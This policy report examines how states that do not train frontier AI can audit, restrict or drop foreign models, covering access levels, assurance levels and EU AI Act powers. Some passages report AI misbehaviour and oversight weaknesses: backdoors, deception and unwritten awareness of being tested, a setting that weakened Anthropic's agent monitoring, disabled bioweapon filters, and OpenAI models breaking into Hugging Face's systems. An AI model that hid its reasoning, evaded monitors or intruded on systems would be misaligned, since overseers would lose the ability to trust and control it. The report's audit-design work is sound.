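# Auditing and refusing frontier AI built abroad: what a government needs

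## States that use frontier AI but do not build it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a letter, write software and summarise a court file, whereas older systems each did one job. A small number of companies train these models, nearly all of them in the United States or China. Governments elsewhere that want one have to buy or download it from those companies.

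Frontier AI can be defined by a model's performance or by the size of its training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators have mostly used the size of the training run. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the two main thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 starts at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of that, 10^25. The performance threshold moves as the field advances, while the legal ones stay fixed until they are amended, so a model can meet one definition and not the other. Performance is probably the more useful test for a government that wants to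 know how its own services compare with the best available.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer, the company that trained the model, can keep the weights and run them on its own or a cloud company's computers. Customers of such a hosted model send text over a network and get text back. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software call a hosted model. This was the most common release route, followed by unrestricted open weights.

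Suppose a pensions ministry uses a model to draft replies to citizens' letters. A clerk pastes in the letter and the case notes, then corrects and signs the draft the model returns. The work looks the same to the clerk whichever sort of model the ministry uses, but control over the parts of the system differs greatly between them.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the ministry's own computers |
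|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer keeps them | The ministry has a copy, and so can anyone else |
| Computers | The developer or a cloud company runs them | The ministry buys and runs them |
| Safeguards (filters, refusal training, monitoring) | The developer sets and changes them | Refusal training comes with the weights; the ministry has to add filters and monitoring |
| Updates | The developer decides when a version changes or retires | Nothing changes until the ministry installs something new, security fixes included |
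| Logs | The developer or cloud company holds the full record; the ministry has what it sent and received | The ministry holds whatever it chooses to record |

Open weights suit a government worried about relying on foreign AI in some respects, because nobody can take back the copy in its own data centre. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, warns that users can strip the safeguards from such models more easily, and that a release is irreversible. If a version turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall it.

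Their size also makes frontier models hard for a ministry to run itself. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on dependence on foreign AI. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, not counting the text the model processes, and a model of that size needs racks of specialised chips to answer at a useful speed. A ministry that rents the chips again depends on a cloud company, though it can take its copy of the weights to another one.

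The loss in quality is fairly small. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so they still count as frontier models under the one-year definition above.

### What makes a state a non-developer state

A non-developer state is a state where no company trains frontier models. The term also covers the EU, which is not a state but legislates on AI as a state would. The United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea are all non-developer states, even though they have AI companies of their own.

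Schwab and colleagues use a definite test to identify a similar group, which they call "AI middle-powers". A jurisdiction qualifies if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above the 10^26 line by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere, their respective developers, train and release general-purpose models but were below the line. One sufficiently large training run in Paris would change France's classification, so the test will need to be applied again after the cutoff date.

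South Korea had five notable models in Stanford HAI's 2025 count, the third most of any country. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", because Epoch AI picks the list by hand and can include a model for its citations or historical significance. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but it belongs to an American company, and the same count attributes its research to Google.

The British case is part of a wider pattern. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work physically happens. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither link is enough to establish government control. For example,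 a state can host a large American data centre and still have no say over the model running there.

These states lack authority in the places where developers decide what a model can do. In the words of Schwab and colleagues, each has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A domestic company like Mistral is useful to the French government as another supplier and as a developer that French inspectors can reach, but it doesn't give those inspectors access to the American model that a French ministry may already be using.

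*Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, distinguishes "developer states" from "deployer states" and is fairly optimistic about the latter. It lists France among the homes of the most advanced developers, a classification that depends heavily on where one draws the line. The paper argues that a deployer state can enforce rules against local businesses that build on a model, because those businesses are many, small and within its jurisdiction. Binding the foreign developer is much harder, so the paper recommends joining with other states to shape international standards.

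The analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues present in order to test, is more pessimistic. He argues that such states' attempts to constrain frontier development were always marginal and are now counterproductive, and that these states should concentrate on how people use the models. This is a serious objection to ambitious regulation but a weaker one to auditing, because the pensions ministry itself deploys AI and cannot tell whether a model is fit to answer pensioners without knowing a good deal about it.

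### How concentrated models and computing power are

Since 2023, every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Notable models come from slightly more countries. Stanford HAI counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Companies produced 87 of that year's 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. Universities working alone produced only one, so a government hoping for a publicly owned alternative has very little to start from.

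Computing power is at least as unevenly distributed. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) gives shares of roughly 75% and 15%, and adds that only 32 countries have any data centres built for AI. On these estimates, all countries other than the United States and China together have between a tenth and a fifth.

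Those figures are for where the chips are located, but who owns them matters more to a customer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American companies may therefore control a good part of the computing power outside the United States.

A strong position elsewhere in the supply chain does not make a state a developer. Taiwan is still on the middle-power list, even though one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

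### Evaluations and audits

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference affects what a government should ask for. An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or tends to do. If the pensions ministry runs 500 old letters through the model and counts how many drafts misstate an entitlement, that is an evaluation. The ministry needs only an ordinary account from the developer to do this.

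An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims, model and practices against a stated standard. It normally includes evaluations, and it also includes what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true. Suppose the developer promises to delete the ministry's letters after thirty days and never to train on them. Testing the model with sample letters can't establish whether the developer keeps that promise. Someone has to go inside the company to examine its storage systems and records and talk to its staff.

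The ministry, or somebody above it, also has to write down beforehand what error rate is acceptable for letters about people's pensions. Without that rule, an auditor who measures a 3% error rate cannot tell whether it is acceptable.

### Three kinds of refusal

A government that dislikes what it finds can decline to adopt the model, bar it from the market, or remove it from services that already depend on it. In public debate, people tend to call all three of these different actions a "ban".

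Declining to adopt a system is the easiest form of refusal. Before the pensions ministry signs a contract, it can choose another supplier or keep writing letters by hand. It needs a reason it can defend under its own purchasing rules, and enough information in time to form one. It does not need any authority over the developer.

Barring a frontier model from the market means stopping others, such as pension funds, law firms and private citizens, from supplying or using it. A ministry cannot do this on its own. It requires a statute, a regulator with the power to apply it to a company abroad, and a penalty large enough to matter to that company. If the model is hosted, the regulator can order the developer to stop serving local customers and check whether it has complied. If the model is open-weight, the regulator can act against companies that sell or host it, but can do little about copies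 already on people's own machines.

Removing a model already in use is much harder than declining to buy it. Suppose the ministry has used the model for two years. Its case software calls the model automatically, its templates and instructions are tailored to that model, and it has moved half the letter-writing staff to other work. The ministry needs a legal right to terminate the contract, but it also needs another model that it has already tested, engineers who can make the switch, and a way to send letters in the meantime. The Tony Blair Institute warns of governments locked into AI systems that are too expensive and politically difficult to change. A ministry in that position may be unable to use its formal power to refuse.

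A state may have some of these powers without the others. It may have an excellent purchasing office but no AI statute, or a strong statute whose enforcement would stop its pensions service within a day.

### Whom the ministry depends on

A ministry that uses a hosted model depends most visibly on the developer, which trains the model, sets the safeguards, and decides when to change or withdraw a version. The developer usually relies on a cloud company, with which the ministry may have no contract. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so an outage or a commercial dispute at the cloud company can interrupt the service even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

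States that use frontier AI also depend on the developer's home government. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, as a US export directive showed in June 2026. Neither the Tony Blair Institute nor Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), thinks most states can escape this dependence. Chatham House suggests that states live with it by specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, pooling sovereignty with other states, or hedging across suppliers from several countries.

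The last dependency, on outside evaluators, is easy to overlook because outside evaluation looks like the remedy for the others. A pensions ministry will not have its own AI testing laboratory, so it relies on evaluators who in turn depend on others' resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) finds that the computers, model access and test tools needed for serious evaluation belong largely to the companies under evaluation or to institutions in a few rich countries. The paper calls the result a "control gap". In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record does not show Kenya running the models itself. A state can take part in a test without being able to repeat it or to start one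 that nobody else wants.

Private evaluators have a similar problem. They mostly get access when a company invites or pays them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. This improves access, but there are already tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

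The main difficulty is that the company under examination controls most of what the examination needs. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies hold the data, the logs and the access to the model, and so largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public hears. The companies also control updates, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. Open weights help with access and unannounced updates, but much less with evidence about how the developer made the model. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted.

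A ministry that uses a foreign model to draft letters might notice that the drafts have begun to misquote a rule about widows' pensions. The developer may have changed the model or adjusted a filter, or the clerks may have started pasting in longer case notes. The developer can find the cause in an afternoon because it has the change records and the old version to compare against, while the ministry has only the bad letters and a support address. Financial auditors also depend on their clients' records, but the law requires the clients to provide them. A state that does not build frontier AI needs comparable leverage over a company whose staff, records and computers are mostly in another country.

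## What an audit has to establish and how much access that takes

The pensions ministry needs to know whether its letters are correct. Its government may have larger worries about the same model, and each requires different evidence. Six questions cover most of what a state could want to know. Can the model give serious help to attackers? Do its safeguards hold? Does it behave as the developer claims? Does it serve another party's interests? Is it fit for a given public service? Does the developer follow its own safety rules?

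An auditor can answer the question about public service with an ordinary paid account, but may be unable to answer the question about other parties' interests even with the most access any developer has so far given an outsider. A state should therefore decide what it wants to know before it asks for access, or it will end up demanding everything and having to justify all of it.

### The evidence each question needs

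Fitness for a public service is the easiest to test. The ministry's trial on old letters is enough if it tests the version the ministry will use, with the instructions and software its clerks use. The trial needs only black-box access, which lets the tester send inputs and read outputs. An audit of the developer can't replace it, because a model could still handle widows' pensions badly even if its developer passed the strictest audit. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of developers and leave particular high-risk uses to separate checks at the point of use.

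How much a model could help attackers is harder to measure, because developers train the version they sell to refuse such requests. If the model won't write an attack on a hospital network, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the skill or was trained to refuse, and someone else may find wording that gets past the refusal. The auditor therefore needs to know how well a version with the safeguards off performs on hacking or biology tasks.

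To test the safeguards, the auditor leaves them on and tries to get past them, which an ordinary account allows. The auditor gets further with access to how the filters score each message and which weaknesses the developer already knows about. OpenAI and Anthropic gave such information to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

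An audit also has to establish whether the safeguards are running at all. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's risk report. Auditors need logs or internal documents to find a gap like this, because testing the public product would not have revealed it.

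What an auditor needs to check whether a model behaves as claimed depends on the claim. To reproduce an advertised test score, the auditor needs the test method and the same version of the model. The auditor also needs to know the test conditions, since a developer that reports results only with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it is. A claim that the model doesn't deceive its users is harder to check from its answers, because a convincing deception reads like an honest answer.

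An AI system can serve another party's interests in two ways. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. For example, it might draft a ministry's letters well until a certain name appears. Checking for a backdoor requires the weights and the training records. Alternatively, the model may be clean while the service around it passes the ministry's letters to someone else, and checking for that requires logs and a list of who can access the data. The American government worries about backdoors in other countries' models, and CAISI's mandate includes looking for them. A state that does not develop its own models has reason to check both American and Chinese models for backdoors.

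An auditor uses records and interviews to check whether the developer follows its own safety rules, just as it does to check the developer's promise to delete the ministry's letters. Suppose the developer has promised to hold back any model that passes a certain score on a hacking test until it has added new protections. The auditor needs the score, its date, the record of the decision to release the model, and an interview with someone who was present when that decision was made.

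For several of these questions, an auditor needs less access to show that a model fails than to show that it passes. An auditor who gets weapon-making instructions out of the public version in an afternoon has shown that the safeguards fail, and needs nothing more from the developer. To conclude that the safeguards hold, the same auditor needs far more time and internal access. So a government can find grounds to refuse a model more easily than it can approve one with confidence, which is some help to a state with little leverage.

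### The kinds of access, step by step

Definitions of access levels differ. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning traces and model versions without refusal training as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts raw traces in a "grey-box" band between black-box and white-box. A government that negotiates for "grey-box access" should therefore list the items it means.

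**Black-box access** is what any customer has. An auditor may get it before release and without the usual cap on queries. That cap can keep a tester from collecting enough answers to draw a conclusion. Black-box access shows only how the model responds to the inputs testers think to try, which are a tiny fraction of those possible, and the results depend on the testers' skill at prompting. Charnock and colleagues judge black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards).

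**Access with the safeguards off** usually means access to a "helpful-only" model, one never trained to refuse, with its input and output filters disabled. The auditor can measure the model's abilities directly and compare it with the public version to estimate how much protection the safeguards provide. The auditor may still miss abilities that take clever prompting or further training to bring out.

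**Reasoning traces** are the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. A customer may see only a summary. With the raw text, an auditor can better distinguish a model that couldn't do a task from one that chose not to, and can catch dangerous reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer. But the trace is incomplete. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from an evaluator specialising in deception by AI, cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model. The model's written reasoning revealed a suspicion of being under test at a rate of 0.8%, while its internal workings pointed to unwritten suspicion at a rate of 6.5%.

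**Probabilities** can reveal mistakes that an auditor might miss by reading answers alone. A model builds its answer out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each candidate for the next token a probability, but customers see only the token it picks. Suppose the ministry's model gives this year's pension rate a 70% probability and last year's 30%. The ministry might have to ask several times before the mistake appeared, whereas the probabilities would show it at once. They don't show why the model assigns them, and a hostile user can work out parts of the model's architecture from them.

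**Fine-tuning** is further training on examples that the auditor chooses. Safety training may stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring that knowledge out again. This gives the auditor a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, which matters most when other people can fine-tune the model too, as with any open-weight model. However, the auditor still sees only outputs, not where in the model the ability sits.

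**White-box access** lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal computation. The auditor can read activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients, which show how a small change in one place would alter the result. The auditor can also look for internal signs of lying when an answer reads as candid, or change the internal state and observe the effect. This access makes backdoors easier to find, but finding them is still far from certain. A trigger could be almost any phrase, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that there is no backdoor. The weights also contain no record of who chose the training data or why.

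**Documents, staff, training records and logs** supply evidence about the company. Risk reports and minutes show what it decided, and interviews help to show whether staff follow those decisions. Training records show what data went into the model and which versions exist. Records of computing use help to check that list, because if the chips ran for much longer than the declared models required, the developer may have trained something it didn't mention. Logs show what the model and its safeguards did in real use. All this evidence is weaker because the developer produced nearly all of it and usually chooses what to hand over.

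An auditor who works inside the company can avoid some of that selection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its internal monitoring and found that changing a single setting made the monitors much less likely to check an AI agent's activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

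### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in the access, time and methods an audit involves. The levels measure how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could in principle be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The main difference between levels is how much the auditor takes on the company's word.

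AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system that takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model, sees reasoning traces and probabilities, and can switch filters on and off. The company provides an organisation chart, interviews with key staff and written statements about how it trained the model. This access is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between policies and paperwork, but it would not catch deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

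AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, some of the training data and interviews across departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks statistically that the model under audit is the one customers are using. This check matters to a ministry because developers may make versions for a single customer with different safeguards. An AAL-2 audit can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

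AAL-3, or high assurance, gives auditors several years of white-box access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision. They watch training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. They should be able to catch most concealment, including a large undeclared training run.

AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant for auditing a company that might cheat at every opportunity. It adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

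Brundage and colleagues give very loose cost estimates: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. A mid-sized state could afford any of these for one or two models, so feasibility limits it more than cost does. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires when it visited Anthropic, but its review fell well short of an AAL-2 audit because one person spent three weeks on part of one company's monitoring.

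A non-developer state that is worried about sloppy testing abroad can make do with AAL-2. If it fears that a foreign developer is hiding something, perhaps under pressure from the developer's home government, it needs at least AAL-3, and there is no sign yet that anyone can provide an audit at that level.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for closed models, and the levels fit open-weight models badly. A state can have white-box access to a downloaded Chinese model without having even an organisation chart from the company that made it.

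### What evaluators get at present

Most outside evaluators work with less access than AAL-1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports in January 2026 and found that evaluators had inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often could not verify, and days of testing time instead of weeks. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and no company appeared to have given any evaluator more than that minimum.

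An evaluation team with three weeks or less can run the tests it already has, but it usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version the team studied for a month may differ from the one the developer releases.

Charnock and colleagues also found no company that had given evaluators more than an outline of its training data, and no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so evaluators may have had more access under private arrangements. They think grey-box access with substantial documentation is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies now.

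Some arrangements give the company a large part in the verdict. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside evaluators for Google DeepMind gave the company their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. The deepest access it reported giving was to a version of its model without refusal training or filters.

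Access improved somewhat during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning traces. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material carried over from METR's previous review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of this sort among the first AAL-1 audits.

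METR's work at OpenAI that summer shows how demanding an investigation can be even when the developer grants access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, studied how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The work was planned for two days but took six. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

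Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such a rule. The rule is still practical for a government, which would not have to know in advance what internal tools the developer has. But it does little good where the developer's own testing is limited.

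### The developers' case against deep access

Developers have serious reasons to keep outsiders away from a model's weights and training details. Anyone who copies the weights has the core of the product and can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. A competitor that learns how the developer trained the model can build a similar one. An intruder who can alter the weights could plant a backdoor that affects every customer, including government ministries.

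Hurel and colleagues rate these risks for each kind of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous. They rate ordinary querying and evaluation results lowest overall, although enough systematic querying can help train a copy. The authors acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project.

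In the most relevant real case cited, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against handing out copies, but a much weaker one against letting an inspector work on the developer's own machines.

Hurel and colleagues left government regulators out of their study, so it doesn't show how risky a foreign state's auditors would be. Developers may well consider those auditors riskier than private evaluators. The report names state-backed groups and competitors as the main threats for model theft, and an inspector from a country with its own AI company can look like both.

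#### Secure rooms

One way to protect secrets during an audit is to let inspectors see them without letting them take anything away. Charnock and colleagues collect precedents from banking and patent litigation. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers, and every inspection is logged. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules of this kind, an evaluator could in some respects be less likely to leak secrets than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

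These precedents are strong evidence that deep inspection is possible. They are less useful for working out how to gain access, because bank inspectors have legal powers, whereas most AI evaluators need an invitation. In nuclear inspection, states must approve each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets. A government that sends auditors to a developer in California should likewise expect someone there to want a say in whom it sends.

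#### Remote inspection

Remote inspection would suit a state that can't keep staff abroad. A developer can build an interface that returns activations or gradients while the weights stay on its own servers. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a processor, go further. They let the auditor run tests without seeing the weights, and they also hide the test questions from the developer. Hiding the questions matters to a pensions ministry, whose best test cases are real citizens' files. AISI and Anthropic have tried such a set-up, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems outside normal service. Remote access also means sending login credentials over the internet, where they can be stolen. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site evaluators.

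#### Cleared staff

Security clearance is the hardest obstacle for a foreign state. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the American government uses classified benchmarks to measure how well new models can hack. It asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the most capable models to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and work with the security agencies, act as independent assessors.

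That could satisfy Washington, but it helps a Canadian or Kenyan auditor only if Washington shares the results, and export controls may keep some information from foreign nationals. A state could have cleared people in the home country examine the most sensitive material and report a conclusion, while its own staff do the rest. This is reasonable for most of the six questions, but it fails when the state wants to know whether the model serves the home government, because the people answering would hold clearances from that government.

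#### When the developer still says no

Developers resist access partly because an auditor may find something embarrassing or grounds for a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. A government should be wary of these clauses unless it treats withdrawal as a finding. Brundage and colleagues want to apply a similar principle from financial auditing to AI audits, so that an auditor draws an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A state can apply this rule to its own purchases without anyone's permission. The EU can also cite the access list in its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

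The table below matches a state's questions to Brundage and colleagues' levels. The matching is a rough inference from their descriptions, since they do not do it themselves. The last column gives the lowest level at which an auditor could vouch for a reassuring answer.

| Question | Least access that gives useful evidence | What that access leaves unseen | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model fit for a given public service? | Black-box access to the exact version and set-up in use | Later changes to the model | None of the four; the ministry runs its own test |
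| Can it give serious help to attackers? | Black-box access with the safeguards off | Abilities that only fine-tuning or expert prompting brings out | AAL-1 for standard tests, AAL-2 for more searching ones |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Black-box access with the safeguards on | Attacks nobody tried; traffic that the filters don't cover | AAL-2 |
| Does it behave as claimed? | The developer's test methods and the same version of the model; reasoning traces for claims about honesty | Motives that never reach the written reasoning | AAL-2 |
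| Does the developer follow its own safety rules? | Documents, staff interviews and logs | Whatever lies outside the sample | AAL-2, or AAL-3 if the state suspects concealment |
| Does the model serve another party's interests? | White-box access, training records and logs | Well-hidden triggers; sophisticated deception | AAL-3, or AAL-4 if the developer itself may be taking part |

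## The legal power to demand an audit

So far, outside evaluators have mostly seen what developers chose to show them. A government that wants the right to see more needs leverage over a company whose offices, staff and computers are abroad. It can set conditions on entry to its market, require the company to keep a representative in the country, write terms into its own purchase contracts, or work through regulators that already supervise the company's customers.

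### Reaching a company abroad

A state can't license a foreign developer's training run, but it can attach conditions to offering the resulting model on its territory. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, for example, apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act can therefore cover a Chinese laboratory that gives its model weights away as well as an American one that sells subscriptions.

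A government enforces an audit requirement by threatening to exclude the developer from its market, so the requirement's force depends largely on the size of that market. A developer would think hard before giving up the EU, but it might leave a country of five million people without much regret, and that country's own ministries would be the first to feel the loss.

A regulator also needs someone to contact. Developers established outside the EU and its associated states have to appoint an authorised representative within that area, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart of the rules. When the regulator sends a request, the developer or its representative has to answer. The developer can't claim that nobody received the request, but appointing a representative doesn't bring the weights, the logs or the people who know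 how the model works into the regulator's territory.

A government can require tests as a condition of purchase without having legal power over developers in general. Japan's 2026 guideline on the government's use of generative AI puts tests into purchasing check sheets, with one verification before release and another after a major model update. Schwab and colleagues point out that these requirements bind only companies that sell to the government. New South Wales makes its agencies complete an AI assessment that asks, among other things, whether staff can shut a system down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. The agency has to find the answers, which gives it a reason to demand them from the supplier. If a pensions ministry buys its model through a cloud company, the contract has to oblige the cloud company to get those answers from the developer, because the cloud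 company may not have them.

Sector regulators have less direct power over AI developers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has issued guidance that licensed financial institutions should have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A developer that refuses the review risks losing one customer, while the customer risks its licence. The regulator can therefore obtain roughly what the customer can negotiate, which may be a lot for a large bank and very little for a small one.

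### Four articles of the AI Act

The EU has the fullest set of powers. Article 55 of the AI Act puts duties on developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, protect the model against intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

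Article 55 leaves the testing to the developer and doesn't require it to let an outsider repeat the tests. Until a European standard exists, a developer may rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that hasn't signed. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

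Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep under the Act, plus any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. The AI Office could use this power to check whether a developer held back a model that scored too high on a hacking test.

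Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which brings together the member states. The office can do this to check whether a developer complies with the Act, but only if it has found the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. The Commission may bring in outside experts and request access to the model, including source code.

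Neither ground covers everything a member state might want to know. A pensions ministry in Lisbon that suspects its model of misquoting the rule on widows' pensions has no right to start an Article 92 evaluation. The AI Office probably wouldn't start one for it either, since an error of that kind is unlikely to count as a systemic risk to the Union. The ministry would have to run its own tests and rely on its contract.

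Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 101*, current to 27 July 2026, a developer that refuses access to its model can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, and disobeying a measure under Article 93, which covers restricting or withdrawing a model. Secondary accounts disagree about the size of the fine for refusing access. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or deny access, but the consolidated text has no such lower tier.

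The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a young laboratory with little revenue could still face a large fine for refusing. For Alphabet, the maximum is 3% of turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion. Before fining a company, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently, hear its side, and weigh the gravity and duration of the offence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or raise the fine. A rich developer with something serious to hide might still decide to refuse and pay.

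### What inspectors can ask to see

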